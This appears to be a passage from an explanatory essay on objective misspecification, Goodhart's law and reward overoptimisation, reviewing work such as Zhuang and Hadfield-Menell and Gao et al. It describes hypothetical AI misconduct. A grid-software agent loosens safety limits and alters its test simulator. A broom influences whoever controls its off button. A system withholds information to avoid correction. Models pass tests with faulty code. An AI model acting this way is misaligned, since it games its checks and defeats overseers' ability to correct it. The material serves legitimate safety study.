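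Social media is the hardest case for this view. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves contrast it with transport, where a crash quickly damages the manufacturer's reputation. With recommendation algorithms, researchers still dispute which harms they cause, companies have arguably neglected safety, and regulators have been slow to act. The algorithms can learn from clicks within seconds, at almost no cost per attempt, while any effect on public life takes years to appear. The real world does little to slow the optimisation of the measured quantity in such a field, and mainly delays the evidence of harm.

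## Why what people want is hard to specify

A social media company could try to include the effect on public life in its algorithm's objective. According to premise 4, such attempts always leave out part of what people want. The omission matters because AI systems can affect things their objectives don't mention.

### The variables an objective omits

Russell argued in 2014 that when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system can affect, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values".

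Suppose a hospital has 100 staff hours a day to divide between treating patients (x) and cleaning wards (y). A program draws up the rota to maximize the number of patients treated, and each hour of treatment serves one patient. The hospital's purpose depends on both activities, and √(xy) is a simple measure of how well a rota serves that purpose.

| Hours of treatment | Hours of cleaning | Objective: patients treated | Purpose: √(xy) |
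|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 80 | 20 | 80 | 40 |
| 95 | 5 | 95 | 22 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Each hour the program moves from cleaning to treatment raises its score, so it keeps moving hours until no cleaning is left, even though the objective doesn't penalize cleaning.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version for objectives that rise with every attribute they include, in a world where more of one attribute leaves less room for the others. If the optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute the objective omits ends at its lowest possible value. This need not be a disaster, since the lowest value may be tolerable.

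The result depends on the shared budget. If the cleaners couldn't treat patients, the program would gain nothing by cutting their hours. Cleaning might also serve the objective, because patients who catch infections take up staff time. The program would then keep some cleaning, but only as much as helped it treat more patients. Russell is therefore right to say "often" rather than "always".

Maximising an objective can also produce extreme versions of the thing it names. *Edge instantiation*, an article on AI alignment, gives the example of a machine that maximises the number of smiling faces. With a fixed amount of material, it can make the most faces by making each one as small as possible, so it produces tiny faces that nobody had in mind.

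The online post *AGI is likely to be cautious* objects that extreme values are likely only when a machine knows its environment perfectly, which no real machine does. Uncertainty does restrain a maximiser, but only over things that might affect its score. A program scored on the number of patients treated has a reason to keep some cleaning if it is uncertain how infections affect that number, but no reason to protect the comfort of the dying, which doesn't affect its score.

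Asking for less seems a more promising remedy. A factory owner could tell a machine to make exactly 15 widgets a day instead of as many as possible. The Alignment Forum post *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* explains why this may not be enough. If v is the number of widgets and the score is −(v − 15)², the average score is

−(variance of v) − (average of v − 15)²

Suppose ordinary production already averages 15, with a standard deviation of 2. The second term is zero, but the first is −4. A machine that cut the standard deviation to 0.1 would raise its score to −0.01, and it could do so by building spare capacity, taking control of its suppliers or preventing people from interfering. Although the target is modest, the machine still scores higher by pushing the variance as low as it can. The gain is small, but the machine has no reason to forgo it if the objective doesn't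 count the resources used or the harm done.

In *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the long-term risks of AI, makes the same point with an example from the film *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the workshop. In the director's version, the broom's objective gives 1 for a full cauldron and 0 for an empty one. Even if the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, adding water may raise that probability slightly, so the broom has a reason to keep pouring. Mickey's preferences would also include −10 for a flooded workshop, −1,000,000 for a death, +0.2 if the result is funny, and a great deal more.

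Adding the missing terms one by one is hard, even for a wish as simple as being able to stop the broom. Mickey could install a button and reward the broom for suspending itself once he presses it. But the broom's expected score could then depend on whether he presses it, so the broom may try to influence him. One repair adds a constant to the reward for suspension, so that the broom expects the same score whether or not he presses the button. This removes the reason to interfere, but the broom then plans as if nobody will ever press the button, and would accept an update that deletes the button from its code. At the time of the talk, MIRI had found no formula that avoided both problems.

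### What contracts leave unwritten

Lawyers and economists have studied incomplete instructions for decades. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's reward function to a worker's contract. A complete contract would state what the worker receives for every action in every possible situation. But people can't foresee every situation, drafting terms takes time and money, and courts can't enforce terms about things they can't observe. Even a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten.

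Some gaps in contracts are deliberate, because the parties expect to know more later and to renegotiate. Similarly, developers release a system with a rough objective and plan to revise it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and that developers should design for them instead of treating each one as an accident.

Yet incomplete contracts mostly work. Suppose an employer pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and one day a vase stands in her path. She walks around it, although her contract doesn't mention vases. A robot that learned to move boxes in an empty room knocks the vase over, and its reward doesn't mention vases either. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute the difference to the implied terms that law and custom add to the worker's contract. If she breaks the vase, she may have to pay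 for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Unlike the robot, she can therefore work out the unwritten term and has reasons to follow it.

Developers can't solve this by adding the norms to the objective, because norms depend on context. If the boxes contain equipment that injured patients urgently need, and going around the vase would take too long, the worker should knock it over. But if those patients consider the vase sacred and believe breaking it will make them worse, perhaps she shouldn't. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems that can consult human norms as situations arise, much as the worker does. They propose this as a research programme and have no working method.

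The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when an employer can measure only part of a job, it can be better to reward that part less strongly than the employer could. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they have a reason to spend less time on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may produce better teaching. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to self-driving cars, where speed is easy to reward and courtesy to other drivers is not. But a developer who weakens the reward for speed gets a slower car.

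The comparison between reward functions and contracts assumes that the employer knows what she wants. Maier and colleagues point out that even one person's preferences are rarely consistent enough for a formula to represent. Suppose someone prefers a quiet job to a well-paid one, a well-paid job to an interesting one, and an interesting job to a quiet one. A score that matched these preferences would have to rank the quiet job both above and below the interesting one, so more careful drafting can't produce one.

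This makes premise 4 true if "fully" means completely, but an incomplete objective isn't necessarily dangerous. It might omit most of what people want and still rule out everything terrible. People with muddled views about jobs, for example, still agree that a flooded workshop is worse than a dry one.

### How much a safe objective must contain

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to calculate how much a designer would have to tell a machine for its objective to be merely safe. Their model has a designer, an agent (the AI system) and an environment. The designer's true reward, r*, gives every possible outcome a value between −1 and 1, where an outcome is everything that happens as a result of the agent's policy.

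The agent doesn't have access to r* and instead receives a proxy, r̂, which the designer may have written as code or derived from people's ratings. The agent then learns exactly how the environment responds to each policy and chooses the policy with the highest expected r̂. Both rewards are consequentialist, meaning they score only outcomes. Marklund and colleagues argue that the promise of superhuman AI depends on rewarding outcomes, because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one.

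The model's definition of catastrophe compares an uninformed policy with an uninformed reward function. An uninformed policy contains no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. A robot that runs on an untrained neural network, for example, will probably fall over and achieve nothing, but the world will stay about as good as it was. An uninformed reward function is unrelated to what anyone wants, such as the output of another untrained network. A superintelligent robot that maximised it would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary formula, and Marklund and colleagues expect the result to be far worse than that of the uninformed policy.

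They set a safety threshold between these two levels and call average performance below it catastrophic. This is a broad use of the word. If doing nothing is worth 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, an agent that averages 0.49 counts as catastrophic, although it may have left people only somewhat worse off than before. The theorem doesn't show that such an agent would kill anyone.

Their main illustration is an imagined coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective rewards it for reducing outages and passing periodic tests in a simulator. Most outages on this grid are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, so outages fall, and then changes the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. The grid is now at risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent that acted at random would do little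 harm, because it would struggle to write a change the engineers would accept.

A designer who has thought of this failure can prevent it by adding a term to the objective. Marklund and colleagues accept that this is true of any particular failure, but they are concerned that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. Their first theorem quantifies this problem.

### The bound on information

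The theorem gives a minimum for the information about r* that the proxy must carry if the agent's average performance is to reach the threshold:

information in bits ≥ D / a

where D = t · log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) · log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b)).

Here t is the threshold. The baseline term, b, is the average true reward from optimising the best uninformed reward function, plus half its standard deviation. The attainability, a, is the chance that an agent that knows the environment reaches the outcome it aims for, taken for the single outcome where this chance is highest. Marklund and colleagues average this chance over all the environments the agent might face. If the proxy carries less information than D/a, the agent's average performance falls below the threshold.

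D is a divergence, a measure of how different two probabilities are. It reflects how much guidance the agent needs to do better than it would with an arbitrary objective. If almost every outcome is worthless, b is close to zero and D is large.

Dividing by a accounts for plans that turn out to be impossible. Marklund and colleagues explain the proof with a simplified case in which each outcome is either safe or unsafe, and all outcomes have the same chance of being attainable. If that chance is one in a million, it is as if the outcomes were sorted at random into a million groups and the agent could reach only one group. The designer has to write the proxy without knowing which group that will be, so the outcome the proxy ranks highest in each group must be safe often enough. Each group requires D bits, so the total is a million times D.

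With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline term of 0.01,

D = 0.5 · log₂(50) + 0.5 · log₂(0.505) ≈ 2.33 bits.

If the attainability is one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, which is less than a typical phone photo. A developer who trains a language model on ten trillion words supplies about 60 terabytes of text, at six bytes a word. If only a millionth of that text contained information about what people want, it would still be 60 megabytes, or 200 times the bound. However, a proxy that meets the bound may still be unsafe, because the theorem gives only the minimum information needed, which may not be enough.

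Marklund and colleagues nevertheless suggest that a designer might need to specify "millions or billions of terabytes". An outcome for the coding agent is a complete record of future requests, data and test logs, which might take terabytes to write down. They treat D as roughly proportional to the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome. Any particular record is very unlikely to be attainable, so the designer needs to list perhaps millions or billions of alternatives.

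The second step carries most of the weight, as the table shows for a threshold of 0.5.

| Baseline term (b) | Highest attainability (a) | Least information required |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.3 kilobytes |
| 0.01 | 1 in a million | 0.3 megabytes |
| 0.01 | 1 in a billion | 0.3 gigabytes |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1.1 megabytes |
| 10^−100 | 1 in a million | 21 megabytes |
| 2^−(16 trillion) | 1 in a million | 1 million terabytes |

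The information needed to pick out a safe record depends on how rare safe records are, not on how long each record is. If one record in a thousand were safe, ten bits would identify a safe one, even if each record filled many terabytes. For D to reach a terabyte, the baseline term has to be about 1 in 2^(16 trillion). In the simplified case, at most that share of the outcomes the agent can reach could be safe. That number might be plausible for a machine that can arrange matter in any way, since most arrangements of matter contain no people, but it is much harder to defend for an agent that edits a grid's software.

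### Testing the assumptions

The first theorem also assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes, so learning that a blackout in Leeds is bad would reveal nothing about a blackout in York. A designer would therefore have to supply information about each outcome separately, and it is unsurprising that the total amount needed is large. People and language models generalise better than this assumption allows.

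Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and prove a second theorem, in which outcomes are grouped into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same reward, and the rewards of different cells are independent. An agent that learns the reward of one outcome therefore knows the reward of every outcome in that cell. The formula stays the same, except that a is now the highest attainability of any cell.

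They argue that this hardly helps. In a deterministic environment, if the outcomes in a cell are all attainable or all unattainable, the cell is no easier to reach than any one of its members, so the bound doesn't change.

Whether attainability works like this depends on the task. If chemistry rules out a drug, it probably rules out every outcome in which that drug cures patients. But the exact record of a year without blackouts depends on the weather, so most of the records in that cell will be impossible in any given year, though one of them may well be possible. If a cell contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the chance that at least one is attainable is about 63%, and the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to 3.7.

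This shows that the theorem may give almost no reason for worry when generalisation works well, but it doesn't show that four bits would make the agent safe. The cells also can't be too broad. A year without blackouts because the engineers repaired the grid has to be in a different cell from a year without blackouts because the agent loosened the safety limits and got lucky. The more such distinctions matter, the smaller the cells have to be, and the less generalisation helps.

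Another assumption is that the agent maximises the proxy exactly and knows the environment perfectly. No trained system does, for the reasons Maier and colleagues gave about errors in training. A weaker agent may be safer, and another theorem by Marklund and colleagues shows that an imperfect proxy can be useful if the agent's capability is suitably limited. They also note that developers usually freeze a model before releasing it, so it isn't explicitly optimising anything while in use. Some researchers worry that it may still behave as though it were.

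The theorems cover only objectives that score outcomes alone, but some ordinary precautions restrict actions. For example, an engineer could forbid the grid agent to edit the simulator, whatever the effect on outages, and the theorems wouldn't apply to an objective that included this rule. Such rules help when people can name the dangerous actions, which is hardest when the agent finds methods nobody has considered.

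Finally, the designer has to fix the proxy before the agent learns about the environment, and so has to plan for a million groups when only one will matter. A designer who could first see which outcomes were within reach and then choose among them would need far less information.

The theorems show what would make safe objectives long: few acceptable outcomes, little knowledge of which ones the agent can reach, poor generalisation and no chance to revise. They therefore don't establish that safe objectives are impossibly long.

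### Models that already understand people

Language models are strong evidence that machines can generalise about human wishes. Any current chatbot will answer, if asked, that a broom shouldn't flood a workshop to make sure that a cauldron is full, and will advise the worker to walk around the vase. Much of the older literature predates such systems, and the difficulty it describes may no longer exist.

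The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell finds it implausible that a machine could be clever enough to overpower humanity but lack the common sense to see that people had not meant it to do that. She calls this idea the myth of "dumb superintelligence". If intelligence includes understanding what people mean, a more capable system should misread them less often.

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett made a narrower argument in 2023. He thought earlier writers had expected it to be hard to build a function that people could inspect and use to measure how good an outcome was by human standards. He did not claim that they had expected advanced AI to misunderstand people. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could already judge ordinary situations about as well as most people. Barnett argued that if a developer can use such a model to score outcomes, a large part of the specification problem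 has turned out to be easier than expected.

The objection defeats some versions of premise 4. A model trained on human writing already contains a great deal of information about human preferences and can apply it to new cases, so nobody now needs to list everything that Mickey cares about. The objection also weakens the claim that designers would have to supply terabytes of instructions.

But MIRI had partly anticipated this development. Its director said in the same talk that developers would need to build systems that learn human values over time, because coding those values by hand was hopeless. He compared this to image recognition, where nobody can write down what a cat looks like but a program can learn it from examples. He expected the remaining problem to be making a system pursue the values it had learned.

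A model can understand a task's purpose without being trained towards it, because RLVR responds only to the verifier's verdict. Suppose a model can tell that a test suite is supposed to detect faulty code, and can also see how to pass the tests with faulty code. Training makes whatever passes more likely. The score doesn't measure the model's understanding of the purpose, and that understanding may even help it find the shortcut. Similarly, the worker in the contract example needs to be able to work out the implied term and have a reason to follow it.

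Mitchell's argument works better against a system that tries to follow instructions but misreads them. A developer can train a model to do what people mean, and language models often do. People disagree about whether a model will keep doing so after further training on scores that sometimes reward something else. Maier and colleagues point out that developers train general-purpose models in several stages with partly conflicting objectives, which makes it harder to guarantee what the final system will do.

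A developer could respond by using a language model's understanding of what people want to score every attempt. This would put Barnett's suggestion into practice, and it works well for some tasks. Rudner and Toner describe a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip without anyone having to define one. People watched pairs of videos and chose the better attempt, and the robot learned from hundreds of these comparisons.

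However, a learned judge is itself a proxy. Maier and colleagues note that a reward model is trained on a limited sample of judgements and has the same errors as any other trained system. Rudner and Toner also describe an Amazon recruitment tool that learned to rate applicants from the CVs of people the company had already hired. It gave lower ratings to CVs that contained terms such as "women's chess club captain", because it had learned whom Amazon used to hire and not who would be good at the job. Today's language models are much better judges, but people check them mainly on ordinary cases, and agreement with people there is weaker evidence about the strange cases that a powerful optimiser might find.

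Premise 4 therefore holds only in a weaker form. People can now convey to a machine most of what they want, which is enough for many uses. But they can't yet show that the score used in training matches what they want in the cases that a very capable system would seek out.

### Objectives left open to correction

All these difficulties are worse when the designer has to state the objective once and for all. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues proposed an alternative called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. It treats the task as a game in which a person and a machine receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. The machine starts with many possibilities for what that might be and narrows them down from what the person does and asks for.

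Uncertainty about the objective gives the machine a reason to accept correction. Suppose it is considering a plan with a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the machine shows the person the plan and lets them stop it, the person will allow the plan if it is good and block it if it is bad, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The machine therefore does better by asking, even though the person might switch it off.

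This incentive to accept correction weakens as the person makes more mistakes or the machine becomes more confident. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, asking is worth 6 − 10e, so the machine does better by ignoring the person once they err more than 40% of the time. If the machine is 95% sure that the plan is good, that threshold falls to 5%. The weaker incentive is fine if the machine's confidence is justified, but a machine that has misread the person from the start may become confident about the wrong purpose.

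Inverse reward design applies a similar idea to a written objective. The machine treats the objective as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind, not as a complete statement of it. A robot whose designer had tested it only in empty rooms would be unsure how to treat a vase, and might slow down or ask. Rudner and Toner reported in 2021 that this approach had produced more cautious behaviour and more requests for correction. They also said that methods for conveying complex objectives were still hard or expensive to use and offered no guarantee against misspecification.

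People can also keep changing the objective while the machine works. Suppose the hospital's rota has reached 80 hours of treatment and 20 of cleaning, and √(xy) measures how well it serves its purpose, where x and y are the hours of each. An extra hour of cleaning is now worth four times as much as an extra hour of treatment, so the manager changes the objective to cleaning. If the program moves ten hours from treatment to cleaning between reviews, the measure rises from 40 to 46, 49 and then 50, when the manager tells it to stop. If it can move 80 hours between reviews, it removes all treatment before the manager looks again, and the measure falls to zero.

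Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this kind of supervision works in their model under certain conditions. The person has to see the whole state of the world and know which attributes currently matter most. The machine must not waste resources, must change the world slowly compared with the time between reviews, and must not prevent the person from changing the objective. Without the condition about waste, the machine might destroy a great deal of something that people value for a tiny gain in its score, so the only sure way to avoid a loss is to turn it off immediately.

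Real cases often don't meet these conditions. For example, the harm a social media algorithm does may not be visible when people review it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add that a system that predicts people will rewrite its objective may withhold information to keep its current one. The reviewers would then be relying on information that the system had filtered.

Marklund and colleagues think continual learning of preferences is a promising way to avoid the problem in their theorems. A designer could give feedback while watching the agent work, and the agent could ask about outcomes it was unsure of. They have not proved that this prevents catastrophe, and they leave open the conditions under which it would. Developers commonly train a model and then freeze it, which allows only a slow version of this process, because a correction to the training objective reaches users only when the developer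 releases an updated model.

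## What strong optimisation does to an incomplete objective

Until developers revise an objective, training keeps selecting for whatever the objective rewards. According to Premise 5, strong selection damages what the objective omits. The proxy may instead just stop being useful beyond some point, so that further training wastes effort but harms nobody. The outcome depends on how the proxy goes wrong and how strongly training optimises it.

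### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms.

- Regressional: selecting for a high score also selects for luck. A university that admits the applicants with the highest exam marks will admit some who had an unusually good day, and their later marks will tend to be lower.
- Extremal: the measure tracks the purpose in ordinary conditions but not in extreme ones. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for, so its readings no longer predict storm damage.
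- Causal: acting on the measure changes what made it informative. A company that builds many windmills in a windy area slows the wind there.
- Adversarial: somebody with other aims responds to the measure. In a story that may be a legend, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the reward.

The regressional effect is unavoidable whenever a proxy is inexact, but it is the mildest, because attempts with high scores are still better than average. Extremal, causal and adversarial effects can leave the score with no connection to the purpose, and several can occur at once. For example, the imagined agent that maintained an electricity grid pushed the grid into unusual conditions and also altered the simulator that was supposed to test it.

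### Proxies that can't mislead

A proxy could be incomplete and still safe to optimise if raising it never made things worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call such a proxy unhackable. Formally, a proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

where J is the average total reward that a policy earns. Training on the proxy could then replace π with π′, which is worse.

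One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, for an owner who values the three rooms equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable even though it ignores the kitchen, because it never ranks one clean room above two.

This works only if the robot can't choose at random whether to clean a room. Suppose one policy cleans the attic 60% of the time and does nothing else. It earns 0.6 on both the proxy and the true reward. A second policy cleans the attic 50% of the time and always cleans the kitchen, which earns 0.5 on the proxy but 1.5 on the true reward. The proxy ranks the first policy higher, even though the second is better.

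Skalse and colleagues prove that the problem is general. When a system can choose among all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks all policies equally. The same is true when the system can choose only among policies that score close to the maximum, or only among those that behave almost deterministically. But if it chooses from a finite list of policies that don't all behave alike, there is always an unhackable proxy that isn't constant and ranks them differently from the true reward.

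The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. The definition is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A proxy counts as hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to find that pair. A dishwashing robot's proxy could fail the test because it gives a low score to a policy that solves climate change, even though the robot would never discover that policy. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of safety for almost every proxy, but it does not estimate how much harm to expect.

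### Purpose plus error

The amount of harm depends partly on how the proxy's errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the proxy score as

M = G + ξ,

where G measures how well an attempt serves the purpose and ξ is the error.

Suppose G and ξ are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The purpose then accounts for half of the variance in the proxy score, so an attempt's expected purpose score is half its proxy score. An attempt with a proxy score of 4 has an expected purpose score of 2, and the other 2 points are expected to be error. High proxy scores therefore tend to overstate the purpose score, but more optimisation pressure still helps, because an attempt with a proxy score of 8 has an expected purpose score of 4.

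In the last column below, the errors have the same average and standard deviation but a much heavier tail, so extreme errors are far more common. The errors follow a rescaled Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed example.

| Proxy score | Expected purpose score, normal error | Expected purpose score, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
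| 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

When the error has a heavy tail, the expected purpose score peaks at a proxy score of about 3, which roughly one attempt in 60 exceeds. At higher proxy scores, it falls back towards 0, the average for unselected attempts. A very high proxy score requires either an extraordinarily good attempt or an extraordinarily large error, and the error is much more likely.

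Very high scores are also much more common when the error has a heavy tail. About one attempt in 2,200 scores above 8, compared with one in 130 million when the error is normal. A developer who sees such a score after a few thousand attempts therefore has good reason to suspect the verifier.

### When more pressure does harm

Optimisation can produce a worse result than stopping earlier or not optimising at all. In the heavy-tailed example, an attempt that scores 8 is usually worse than one that scores 3, but still better than an attempt picked at random.

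This is true of independent errors in general. Suppose a developer picks at random among the attempts that score above some cutoff. A good attempt needs less luck than a bad one to clear the cutoff, so it is at least as likely to clear it, whatever the shape of the error's tail. On average, the selected attempt is therefore no worse than an unselected one. Independent error can remove all the benefit of optimisation, but it can't produce the damage predicted in premise 5. That damage requires errors that depend on the purpose in a way that makes high scores easier to reach through bad outcomes than through good ones.

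El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked out several cases. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Majka and El-Mhamdi added cases in which the error depends on the purpose.

| Purpose and error | Expected purpose score as pressure grows | Regime |
|---|---|---|
| Independent; purpose has the heavier tail | Keeps rising, and the proxy stays informative | No Goodhart effect |
| Both normal | Keeps rising, but the proxy becomes less informative about which top attempts are best | Benign |
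| Independent; purpose bounded, error exponential | Rises, then levels off | Weak |
| Independent; purpose bounded, error heavy-tailed | Rises, then falls back to the average | Strong (2024 paper), weak (2025 paper) |
| Heavy-tailed error, largest where the purpose score is low | Falls to the lowest possible value | Strong |
| Error's tail heavier the worse the outcome | Falls without limit | Infinite |

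The two papers use "strong" differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang apply it when the purpose score falls as the proxy score rises among the top attempts. Majka and El-Mhamdi use it only when the purpose score falls to its minimum. Anyone whose argument relies on "strong Goodhart" therefore has to say which sense they mean, because in the first sense the result may be no worse than doing nothing.

Dependence between purpose and error does not always cause harm. If both are normally distributed, more pressure lowers the purpose score only when the proxy is negatively correlated with the purpose from the start, which ordinary testing would reveal. The dangerous cases are harder to detect. In the infinite regime, El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an error that has zero mean and the same variance however good or bad the outcome is. Only the error's tail changes with the outcome, so checking the mean and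 variance would not reveal the problem.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also show that an error distribution with a lighter tail isn't always safer. In their example of the strong regime, doubling the cutoff reduces the expected purpose score to a quarter of its previous value for one error distribution, and to an eighth for another with a lighter tail.

The point at which stronger selection becomes counterproductive varies enormously. For a bounded purpose and an error with a heavy, power-law tail, El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule for how selective to be, based on the correlation between proxy and purpose. With a correlation of 0.9, it is unwise to select fewer than about half of the attempts. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. When the purpose also has a power-law tail, the harm can begin much later. In one of their examples, it began at roughly the top 1 in 4 million,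 whereas the rule for a bounded purpose would give about 1 in 256 for the same ratio of error to purpose.

Assuming independence simplifies the mathematics but is often unrealistic. A reader reviewing *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an Alignment Forum post with a similar result about tails, objects that people usually worry about Goodhart's law because a proxy behaves differently in different domains. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give an example in a simulated recommendation system whose users come to like whatever it has shown them. The test used to choose among 100,000 versions of the system underestimated this effect. Test scores and true scores had a correlation of 0.8, but the version with the best test score had a true score of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best available version. El-Mhamdi and Hoang caution that such a simple simulation is not compelling evidence about real systems.

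### Competition for the same resources

Harm can arise without random error. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, it comes from competition for shared resources, which is also why the hospital rota ended up with no cleaning.

Their main example is a content recommendation platform. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. The platform can reach any combination in which the squares of the four quantities add up to no more than 100. Suppose it begins with plenty of diversity and well-being, and neither can fall below zero.

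| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, optimising the proxy also improves the true total, because the platform had neglected revenue and engagement. The total peaks when all four are equal and then falls below its starting value. The final step raises the proxy by 1% and lowers the total by 12%. Near the proxy's maximum, tiny gains in the proxy can come with large losses in what it omits.

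In this example the damage is limited, because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, complete optimisation of the proxy eventually pushes the true value below any given level, however low.

This happens only if gains elsewhere can't make up for the losses indefinitely. If more revenue could always compensate for lower well-being, the true value might never collapse. Skalse and colleagues summarise the condition as decreasing marginal utility and increasing opportunity cost. Each extra unit of something is worth less and requires giving up more of everything else.

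The model also assumes that people always want more of every attribute, that every attribute uses some of the shared resources, and that the system maximises the proxy fully rather than stopping early. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result therefore strongly supports premise 5 where goods compete for resources and the minimum level of one would be intolerable, but it doesn't cover all incomplete objectives.

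### Measuring the peak

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall in language models. Asking people to judge answers throughout training would have been expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained other reward models, the proxies, on its labels. They then optimised language models against a proxy and checked how the gold score changed.

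They used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other method was reinforcement learning. For both, they measured pressure by how far the model's answers had drifted from those of the starting model. The measure was the KL divergence, the usual choice for the drift term D in the RLVR formula. If d is the square root of that divergence, the gold score R followed these curves, with constants α and β fitted separately for each:

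best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

In each formula, α sets the early gain and β the later loss. The peak is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. If the curves held that far, the gold score would return to its starting value at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and about 2.7 times for reinforcement learning. Both constants depend on the size of the proxy model and how much data it learned from, so there is no single safe distance.

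Larger language models gained less from optimisation because they started out better. Their gold scores peaked at about the same drift as those of smaller models, so in this experiment the more capable models did not exploit the proxy sooner. Reinforcement learning drifted further than best-of-n for the same gain or loss in gold score.

Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train directly on human preferences without a separate reward model. Longer answers are known to win higher ratings, but correcting for length didn't remove the decline. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows overoptimisation, but less with each round. How the peak depends on the amount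 of preference data is less clear. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount but found no explicit law for it.

These experiments are good evidence that a learned proxy can become counterproductive at levels of optimisation that developers actually reach. They are weaker evidence about harm to people, because the gold model is also a neural network with its own errors, and a fall in its score shows only that the two networks' scores have diverged.

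### Choosing how hard to push

If the purpose score rises before it falls, some limited amount of optimisation is better than either none or the maximum. Marklund and colleagues prove a version of this, which they call Goldilocks' Law, in their model of a designer who can convey only limited information about what people want. They start from the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. The agent then chooses probabilities P for its policies so as to maximise

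λ · (expected proxy reward) − KL(P ‖ P₀),

where P₀ gives each of those starting policies the same probability and λ is the optimisation pressure. However little information the designer can convey, there is some proxy and some λ above zero for which the agent does better than the starting policies. The theorem needs a finite number of policies and outcomes, and some chance that the starting policies differ in true value.

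For example, suppose there are two starting policies, one worth 0.5 and the other 0.7, and nobody knows which is which. Choosing at random is worth 0.6 on average. If a proxy gives the better policy one extra point and λ is 1, the agent chooses that policy 73% of the time and averages 0.65. If the proxy gives the extra point to the worse policy instead, the agent averages 0.55. The theorem guarantees that some helpful proxy exists, but the designer's proxy may not be helpful. The theorem also doesn't establish how large λ can safely be.

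Marklund and colleagues note that, in practice, developers limit optimisation pressure by penalising drift from a starting policy or by stopping training early. Gao and colleagues found that a drift penalty did not measurably improve the gold score reached at a given amount of drift, so in their setup the penalty did no better than stopping earlier.

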